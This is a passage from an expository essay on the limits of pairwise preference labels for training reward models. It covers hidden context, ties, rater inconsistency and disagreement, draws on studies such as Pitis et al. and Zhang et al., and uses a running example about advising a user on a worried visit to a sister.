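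Binary labels are probably good enough for a developer choosing between two styles of answer to everyday questions, where little is at stake on any prompt. The case for asking how strongly raters prefer an answer is much better when the same model handles both spelling and medicine. Even then, the result that Zhao and colleagues cite suggests that a modest number of these questions could be enough, rather than one for every pair, provided that raters answer on a scale that means the same thing for a poem as for a drug dose.

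## Exceptions and conditions

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, divided value judgments into basic and non-basic ones. A person's judgment is basic if no change in their factual beliefs would make them revise it, and non-basic otherwise. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes Sen's example of someone who says that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. If they would take this back on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer, the judgment is non-basic. Someone who thinks no facts could justify killing a person holds a basic judgment against killing.

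The rater who chose answer B about the sister made a non-basic judgment, because they would have chosen A if she might be in danger. The triplet omits the condition "unless she may be in danger". A rater who wanted the assistant to ask first in every conceivable emergency would have produced the same record, so the label stores a non-basic judgment as if it were basic.

Sen also distinguished judgments that settle a choice from judgments that other reasons can outweigh. Calling one thing "nicer" than another doesn't commit anyone to choosing it, because it may cost too much. Respect for the sister could likewise be outweighed. One rater may think that danger outweighs respect, so the user should go but leave again if she turns out to be fine. Another may think that respect stops mattering once there is danger. Both would choose A over B in an emergency, so they would have to compare a different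 pair of answers to reveal the difference between their views.

### The prompt as a partial description

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) turn Sen's distinction into a model of preference labels. They start by noting that human raters agree on only about 65% of binary comparisons. Many comparisons, perhaps most, require a non-basic judgment. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

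In their model, a user has an intent $i$, which includes the user's goals and situation. An answer $y$ has a utility $u(i, y)$ that depends on the intent and not directly on the prompt:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i, y_1) - u(i, y_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the intent in place of the prompt. The user writes a prompt $x$ that only partly describes the intent. The rater guesses the intent from the prompt and chooses based on that guess.

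Extra information about the intent is a context, $z$. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true advantage of answer B over answer A in context $z$, and let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of that context given the prompt. If we know only the prompt, B's advantage is the average

$$\Delta = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \Delta_z$$

A reward model can go wrong by misjudging the answers within a context or by misjudging how likely each context is. With hats for the model's estimates, Pitis and colleagues prove that

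$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z|}_{\text{error within known contexts}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|}_{\text{error in guessing the context}}$$

Here is the sister case with invented numbers:

| Context | True probability | Model's probability | True advantage of B | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
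| She wants to be left alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | +2 | +1.5 |
| She may be in danger | 0.1 | 0.3 | −6 | −4 |

B's true average advantage is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 6 = 1.2$. The model calculates $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.15$, so it ranks A slightly higher, and its error is 1.35. The first sum in the bound is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.65$ and the second is $1.5 \times 0.2 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.1$, so the bound is 1.75. The actual error is smaller because the model's two misjudgments of the answers partly cancel.

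In this example, the model ranks both pairs correctly when given the context, but it gets the overall order wrong because it overestimates the chance of danger. Both of its probabilities are off by 0.2, but the one for danger contributes 0.8 of the 1.1 because an error in a context's probability matters more when the model assigns that context higher stakes.

If the sister is in danger and the model assigns probability 1 to her wanting to be left alone, the bound becomes $|-6 + 4| + |-4 - 1.5| = 7.5$. If the model correctly predicts the danger, only the first term, 2, remains. A wrong prediction adds nothing to the bound when it doesn't change the preference, such as when the model identifies the user as a brother but she is another sister.

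The split between error from guessing the context and error from misjudging the answers depends on how much the context specifies. With no context, all of the error counts as misjudging the answers, while a context like "the preferred answer is B" makes judging them trivial and leaves only the context to guess. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. They suggest that developers might do better to pay people to specify contexts than to rank more answers to vague prompts, because a prompt probably has fewer relevant contexts than possible answers.

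The bound follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any estimates but doesn't show that either error is small in practice. Ordinary reward models don't calculate the probability of a context, so a developer can't get the two errors directly from a trained model. The bound also assumes the target is average utility, whereas ordinary training over hidden contexts follows the Borda count.

### A dataset in which every preference flips

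The proposal is useful only if models can judge answers correctly once they know the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two answers and two contexts, and the preferred answer changes with the context. A model that ignores the context therefore scores about 50%.

One prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The context for judging them is either a criterion or a scenario. A criterion specifies the quality that matters, such as verified nutritional facts. A scenario only describes the user, such as a student writing a final project for a nutrition class, and the model has to infer what that user needs.

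GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and answers, starting from about 42,000 prompts. The researchers told it to avoid pairs of criteria that were simple opposites, such as brevity and detail, and to make both answers good. It then checked its own examples and was told to reject doubtful ones. This left 10,167 matched pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. In a small check, people who judged the examples without seeing the intended answer agreed with it at least 95% of the time.

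| Judge | Correct with criterion | Correct with scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same Mistral model after training on the dataset | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97.0% | 95.0% |

Stating the context raised every model from chance to a clear majority of correct answers. Scenarios were harder than criteria for every model. In the sister case, "put her safety first" is a criterion, while "she has epilepsy and lives alone" is a scenario from which the model must infer that safety comes first.

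Training the Mistral model nearly closed the gap, though its training examples were made the same way as the test examples. On a separate set of answers written for different system prompts, the model improved from 67.9% to 78.7%. Pitis and colleagues also say they made the examples fairly easy to judge, to avoid invalid ones. Because a model wrote the examples, the results show how well reward models can apply a stated condition, but not which conditions real users have or how often those conditions reverse a preference.

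### Context that models ignore

Pitis and colleagues also gave the models instructions that should have reversed their usual judgments. In one case, the instruction was that the user wanted bad examples, so poor answers should get higher ratings. This should have reduced agreement with the labels in one public dataset to well below half, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model's agreement only fell from 88.3% to 86.5%. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, with 30.9% agreement, and the newly trained Mistral model had 29.3%.

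Later tests found similar weaknesses in newer models. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, with 16 sets of style preferences. A judge had to pick the answer that suited a given user. The best judge scored about 42% with no user profile and just under 75% with a full profile, which contained about 200 statements on values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%.

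That last figure is partly a result of the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly from the relevant statements. The gap still shows that the judges could apply the right statement when given it, but often failed to find it among the others. When a user's values and style preferences pointed to different answers, the judges tended to follow style.

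A model might learn a user's context from past choices instead of a written profile. Pitis and colleagues created five fictional users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each of them would. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile of each user from a few of those choices, and the trained Mistral model used the profile to predict the user's other choices.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
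|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Pitis and colleagues conclude that a profile inferred from 16 to 32 of a user's choices gives most of the benefit of the true profile. For one of the five users, though, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%. GPT-4 Turbo also generated the users, made their choices and inferred their profiles, and real people are probably less consistent than these simulated users.

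These profiles also describe general tastes, which affect many choices, but an exception may affect very few. If danger comes up in one prompt in 50, a sample of 32 choices has about a 52% chance of containing no such prompt. The profile might correctly include the user's respect for other people's privacy but omit the one condition under which the user would set it aside.

*CUPID* (2025) tests whether language models can use earlier conversations to infer preferences that a user holds only in some contexts. Fewer than half of the preferences that each of the ten models inferred were correct, and each model found fewer than 65% of the preferences it should have found.

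Some reward models barely use the past choices they are given. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reversed the labels on a user's past choices, which should have led a model to reverse many of its predictions. A model with half a billion parameters changed only 6.83% of its predictions on one dataset and 20.82% on another. Explicitly telling it to attend to the labels raised the first figure only to 8.98%.

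Developers could instead train a reward model specifically to use such choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a training objective that treats example choices on different prompts as evidence of a shared criterion. The model uses these choices to estimate how likely one answer in a new pair is to be preferred, and how uncertain that estimate is.

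### Situations, requests and absolute limits

Some preferences depend on the situation, such as "Ask first, unless she may be in danger." Others depend on what the user requests, such as "Don't criticise the sister unless the user asks for an opinion." Survey respondents sometimes express this kind of condition by writing "unless requested". Others are absolute limits that no situation or request is supposed to override, such as "Never help the user track her phone in secret."

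Conditions that depend on the user's request should be the easiest to learn from labels, because an explicit request is part of the prompt. A developer can collect comparisons on two versions of a prompt, one with the request and one without. Reward models still handle such differences poorly. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers in different styles for each of 1,097 tasks. The models then wrote four versions of each prompt, each calling for one of those answers. For a question about armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

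The best of 24 reward models scored the right answer higher in 69.97% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It selected the right answer from all four options 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models generated this dataset too, and the researchers checked a random 20% of it by hand.

A finite set of choices can fit both an absolute limit and a strong tendency. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its helpfulness and subtracts a penalty $k$ if the answer helps with secret tracking. In every training pair, raters reject the tracking answer, which is never more than 3 points more helpful than the alternative. A penalty of 4 and an infinite penalty both fit all of these choices. If the tracking answer to a new prompt is 5 points more helpful than the alternative, the model scores it higher with a penalty of 4 but still rejects it with an infinite penalty.

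Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve this. If a rater respects the limit in all of 300 randomly chosen comparisons, we can be about 95% confident that they would break it in no more than 1% of similar cases. But any exceptions to a rule against secret tracking are probably extreme cases, which a random sample hardly ever contains. Reinforcement learning may also lead the language model to produce answers unlike any the raters saw, and the size of the penalty matters most for those answers.

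Sen noticed the same asymmetry in arguments about values. If someone changes their mind about a judgment even once, that proves it is non-basic, but no number of cases in which they keep to it proves that it is basic. With preference labels, even the proof that a judgment is non-basic is less certain, because one reversed choice could be a slip.

Asking the person directly doesn't remove the difficulty either. As Putnam reports, Sen pointed out that nobody has considered every possible circumstance, so someone who sincerely says "never" may still make an exception in a case they hadn't thought of. But unlike the person's choices, the word "never" shows that they mean the rule to cover unfamiliar cases, so a developer can make it a fixed rule instead of a penalty that enough helpfulness can outweigh.

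### When the prompt leaves out the deciding fact

A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so it can learn the exception from prompts that hint at danger. This works when the prompt contains the deciding fact and the dataset includes comparisons both with and without it. The retrained Mistral model shows that a fairly small network can then apply conditions as reliably as people do, at least on easy examples.

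But prompts often omit such facts. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% called for opinions or personal values, and 18% lacked information essential to an answer, with some queries in more than one group. Three language models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context. In one of the paper's examples, "Is coffee good for you?", an answer about antioxidants and alertness could be a bad one for a user with high blood pressure.

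The researchers added context as short follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the user has hypertension, and asked people to compare responses from three pairs of models. When raters saw the context, their agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points. When the models had also seen it before responding, agreement rose by about 3 to 9 points, and only the largest increase was statistically significant. Raters who saw the context also relied less on style and other surface features to explain their choices.

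Context can change which model appears better, but for different reasons with human and machine raters. With no context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. Showing the context only to the raters didn't change the order for this pair or the other two pairs of models. People preferred GPT-4o, by 53% to 33%, only when both models had used the context to write their answers. When the raters were language models, showing the context only to them reversed the order in all three pairs. Each human comparison used only 100 queries, so it could have missed small effects.

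Missing information about the user matters most when a wrong answer can do harm. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (*Safe for Whom?*, 2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model rated the safety of each response twice, once for an unspecified user and once for a user with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as an isolated person with a low income and a chronic illness, the profile lowered the rating from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

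Kempermann and colleagues then included as many as five facts about the user in the prompt, choosing the ones that people said they would be most likely to mention. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but remained about a point below the rating from a judge given no information about the user. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety worked no better, largely because the two groups chose nearly the same facts. The researchers did not check the judge model against human experts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

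A rater who sees only the prompt is like the judge without a profile, and so is a reward model trained on that rater's labels. In the numerical version of the sister case, always giving answer B scores 1.2 points more on average than always giving A. An assistant with information about whether the sister was in danger could give A when she was and B when she wasn't, which would score $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ points more on average than always giving A. That information would therefore add 0.6 points per conversation on average, and more labels on the same prompt can't provide it.

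The assistant can ask for the fact, as answer B does, and a reward model can then read the user's reply in the next turn. Training on preference labels may discourage this, since raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data tended to prefer direct advice to a clarifying question. The assistant can also give a conditional answer, telling the user to go at once if the silence is out of character or the sister has been ill, and otherwise to find out more first. Raters can choose such an answer only if a model happens to generate it. Even then, a rater who has one situation in mind may prefer a shorter answer that covers only that situation.

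## Doubt, indifference and disagreement

Even when the prompt contains the deciding fact, a rater may not have a clear preference. A rater who reads that the sister has epilepsy and lives alone may still hesitate between the two answers, or may think they are equally good. If the interface has only two buttons, the rater has to click one, and the triplet looks the same as one from a rater with a clear preference.

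Hesitation also makes a split vote harder to interpret. Like the 75% choice rate, the split may come from groups with firm, opposing views or from individuals who waver, and people disagree only in the first case.

### What a forced choice merges

Five raters might all click B. One finds the answers equally good. Another would choose A if the sister were in danger, but can't tell from the prompt whether she is. A third cares about both the sister's privacy and her safety and can't say which matters more here. A fourth has never thought about how a chatbot should handle family quarrels and has no opinion. The fifth didn't read the answers.

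| State of the rater | What would change the choice |
|---|---|
| Indifference | A small improvement to answer A |
| Doubt about the facts | Learning that the sister is in danger |
| Inability to rank two goods | A large improvement to A, but not a small one |
| No opinion | Different wording, or whatever the rater happened to notice |
| Carelessness | Moving the buttons |

Indifference and inability to rank are easy to confuse. If a rater is indifferent between two answers, correcting a typo in answer A should make them prefer A. A rater who can't weigh privacy against safety will probably still be unable to choose after the correction, because the typo has little to do with the difficulty.

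If raters are unsure of the facts, a developer should write a fuller prompt, and if they are careless, the developer should find different raters. If they can't rank two goods, the assistant could explain the trade-off and let the user decide. But when a pair has many labels that split about evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers nearly the same score, whatever mixture of these raters produced the labels.

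### What a tie button adds

DPO needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so developers usually throw ties away. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar answers before DPO. The paper adapts two older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model to keep these pairs in training.

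Rao and Kupper proposed one of them in 1967. They assumed that a judge can't perceive differences smaller than some threshold $\alpha$ and declares a tie instead. If $\Delta$ is the score of A minus that of B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equally good answers tie half the time. For a score gap of 1.10, the models then predict:

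| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75% | – | 25% |
| Rao–Kupper | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Davidson | 40% | 46% | 13% |

Among raters who pick a winner, Davidson's model keeps the odds of A over B at 3 to 1, while the Rao–Kupper model raises them to 5 to 1. So the same scores imply different choices depending on how the developer interprets ties.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarisation. Adding nearly tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one answer marked as the winner, made the trained models worse. The versions with a tie outcome could use the same pairs without that loss. Adding ties also kept the models closer to their starting point. This makes sense because, if people choose each answer half the time, the ideal policy keeps the answers' relative probability the same as in the starting model.

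No rater declared a tie in these experiments, though. For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and treated the two with the closest automatic quality scores as tied. The results therefore apply to answers of equal quality, but may not apply to ties that people declare out of doubt or because they have no opinion.

People seem to use tie buttons for more than marking two answers as equal. On public leaderboards, a draw counts as a sign that two chatbots are equally able, much as in chess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this assumption with four rating systems on three datasets and found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by a relative 1–3%. The difficulty or subjectivity of a question predicted draws better than the gap between the chatbots' ratings did.

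Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgments, found that the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across raters, and that those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. These raters may have missed real differences or been more honest about their doubts.

Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide" would distinguish some of these cases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF data may not reflect genuine preferences. They recommend options such as "unsure" and "cannot judge", with no penalty for using them, and cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. The main risk is that raters will use the option to skip hard cases, which are often the ones where values matter most. Asking for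 a brief reason would make skipping less attractive and show whether the rater lacked facts or saw a conflict between goods, though each label would cost more.

Some signs of doubt can be recorded without extra effort from raters, but ordinary labels don't include them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers before choosing. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with other raters more often, while rereading was more common among raters who agreed.

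### Asking the same question twice

Asking a rater the same question again shows whether their choice is steady. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants favoured the same answer in 68% of all 75 comparisons. We would expect that rate if people chose their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better.

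Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. That gives 100 repeats per rater, enough to estimate a repeat rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. With 20 repeats per rater, near the minimum they recommend, the margin is about 18 points. A developer could use these repeat rates to find very erratic raters but not to rank the others.

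Repeating a comparison is more informative if one thing is changed. Swapping the positions of the answers exposes a rater who always clicks the left button. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shows whether the choice depended on the wording, and adding a fact can show whether the rater was in doubt about that fact. None of these tests proves that a consistent choice reflects what the developer wanted to measure, because people can misunderstand a question the same way every time.

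### Answers from people without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer despite having no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

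A different problem, described by the psychologist Paul Slovic in 1995, is that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. For example, people may choose option A over option B but give B the higher rating when asked to score them separately. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

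Someone with a constructed preference about the sister might choose B after noticing the word "respect" and A after noticing the word "danger". Both considerations matter to them, so the choice contains some information about their values. Someone with a non-attitude chooses without any such considerations.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, using ratings from 0 to 100 rather than pairwise labels. They found 136 cases in which one person gave very similar material scores at least 15 points apart. Only 44 of these involved exactly the same prompt and response from the same model, and the researchers classified those by hand.

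| Classification | Cases | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

In the most extreme example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. Another person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classify this as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem balanced or evasive. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which suggests they hadn't read it properly the first time.

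These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how common non-attitudes are. The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of those, not of all ratings. They also inferred people's states of mind from the content, partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and present this as support for their categories, but the result may partly reflect that criterion.

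The greeting example is also limited evidence about pairwise labels, because a person may think the greeting is fine each time but have no fixed idea of where "fine" belongs on a 100-point scale. A comparison needs no scale, so the same person might choose the friendly greeting over a rude one every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that scale confusion could explain some cases, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But most pairwise datasets contain no repeated comparisons, so nobody can check how often those preferences are stable.

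The researchers also tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Whether these two prompts are equivalent is debatable, since their average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7.

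### Whether unsteady raters change the result

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing high-inconsistency raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis did not use repeated items. For each rater and each type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the type}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the rater's scores}}$$

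A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within one type of harm as across a random group of prompts. The researchers split raters at the median, so excluding the less consistent group removed about half of them. They then repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as harmful.

Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, so removing the less consistent half alone probably had a smaller effect than that figure suggests. The ratio may also make careful raters look inconsistent if they score a harmless question about school records differently from an attempt to steal them. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 looks very consistent.

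A more important finding is that the less consistent raters were also more lenient, by 13.2 points on average. This bears on the common reply that noise averages out over many labels. Let $q$ be the share of labels from people with no opinion, $p$ the share of people with an opinion who choose B, and $b$ the rate at which people without one click B. The observed rate is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-q)\,p + q\,b$$

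Suppose 90% of people with an opinion prefer B, but 40% of labels come from people without one, who choose at random. B wins 74% of the time, so the order is right, but the fitted score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. If instead only 60% of people with an opinion prefer B, and those without one choose the longer answer, A, 90% of the time, B wins only 40% of the labels. The fitted order is then wrong, and collecting more labels would increase the statistical confidence in it.

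Another reply is that a richer statistical model could handle these problems by giving each rater and item its own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that an answer with no information about values needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, and that a single noise setting treats the two as differing only in degree. In practice, with one label per pair and no repeats, the data also usually can't show which extra noise belongs to which rater, so the richer model has to rely on its assumptions.

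Inattention probably explains part of the raters' inconsistency, since someone can pass an attention check and still rush through a dull greeting. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content. Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in PluriHarms, so a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by background. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters produces better reward models, so their results are a good reason to include repeats in new datasets, but not yet to discard half the raters in old ones.

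### Moral judgments that change over time

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, provide direct evidence from pairwise choices. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeated scenarios.

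On average, participants chose something other than their most common answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the scenario involved more trade-offs, when they weighed more features and when they took longer to decide. These patterns suggest that the changes were not just random slips.

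Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to see whether participants' priorities had changed. The 147 people whose choices and models were steadiest relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, which would make their later choices the better guide, or they may have become tired and started ignoring information, which would favor their earlier choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

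Another 153 people made unsteady choices, and the models trained on each person's choices changed from session to session. These models made errors 16 percentage points more often than those for the steadiest group. Some of that difference is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time and departs from it at random, no model can predict more than 80% of their choices. But in three of four tests, errors in the unsteady group also increased with time since training, as they would if people's priorities were drifting.

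The participants were ordinary people making hypothetical decisions about kidneys, so the rates at which they changed their choices may not apply to doctors or chatbot raters. But a developer who trains a model on last year's labels faces the same question of whether people who would now choose differently have learned something, forgotten something or just wavered.

### When raters disagree with each other

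*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement in two datasets whose individual labels had not been public before. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between a person's two ratings as a preference. A pair counted as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them did so clearly. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

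The researchers then read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes of the disagreement. A pair could have more than one, and these were the most frequent:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as headings and lists | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
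| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste or from unclear tasks, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. In one example, raters disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better, and neither preference seems like a mistake.

The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters, however, and their own classifications agreed only moderately. They also had no repeated judgments, so they couldn't separate stable differences between people from wavering. If $p_i$ is the probability that rater $i$ chooses B and $p$ is the average over raters, the variation in choices on a pair has two parts:

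$$p(1-p) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{wavering}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

When raters split evenly between A and B, the total variance is 0.25. All of it comes from wavering if every rater chooses at random, and all of it comes from disagreement if half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B.

The available figures suggest that wavering could be substantial. Pitis and colleagues put agreement between different raters at about 65%. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier choices only slightly more often, at 68%. Taken at face value, these rates imply total variation of 0.175, of which 0.16 is wavering. But they come from different datasets, and the repeat rate comes from a very small sample. The calculation therefore justifies collecting repeat labels but does not establish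 how much disagreement is real.

Wavering is a less convincing explanation when raters clearly prefer opposite answers. This happened in 74 of 500 test pairs in MultiPref and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues used the same test pairs to see whether Bradley–Terry reward models favored one answer less strongly when raters disagreed. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever answer it scored higher. "Majority" models learned from one combined label per pair, and "all" models from every rater's label.

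| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters declare a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Raters diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters clearly prefer opposite answers | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The models gave pairs that raters disagreed on nearly the same probabilities as pairs they agreed on. Training on every label moved the probabilities for all pairs closer to even but did little to separate the two kinds. In MultiPref, the probabilities were furthest from even where raters clearly preferred opposite answers. This may be because such answers often differ in something conspicuous, such as length, which a reward model learns to score strongly because most raters like it. Answers that people call tied tend to be more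 alike, and the models did give those pairs lower probabilities.

Language models acting as judges showed a similar pattern. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When a prompt was unclear, the judge scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.94. Training an assistant on such scores could therefore lead it to ask fewer clarifying questions, as could training it on the human labels in HH-RLHF.

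### Reward models that predict a spread

A single score per answer can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one that divides people. Zhang and colleagues therefore train reward models that predict a distribution. In one version, each answer has an average score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely raters' scores vary. The difference between two answers then follows a bell curve:

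$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

Here $\rho$ allows for people who score similar answers alike. During training, the researchers set it from the share of raters who declared a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear one. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations until these ranges match the raters' labels.

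Suppose A's average score is 0.2 higher than B's and $\rho$ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that 85% of raters will declare a tie. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 27% will clearly prefer A, 21% will clearly prefer B and 19% will declare a tie. A Bradley–Terry model with the same gap would predict that 55% will prefer A in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar model, but their training method ignored ties and the difference between slight and clear preferences. Zhang and colleagues also built a version for HelpSteer2 that predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5. It marks an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

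AUROC measured how well each model detected diverging pairs. It is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, earlier method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
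| Average and spread, new method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

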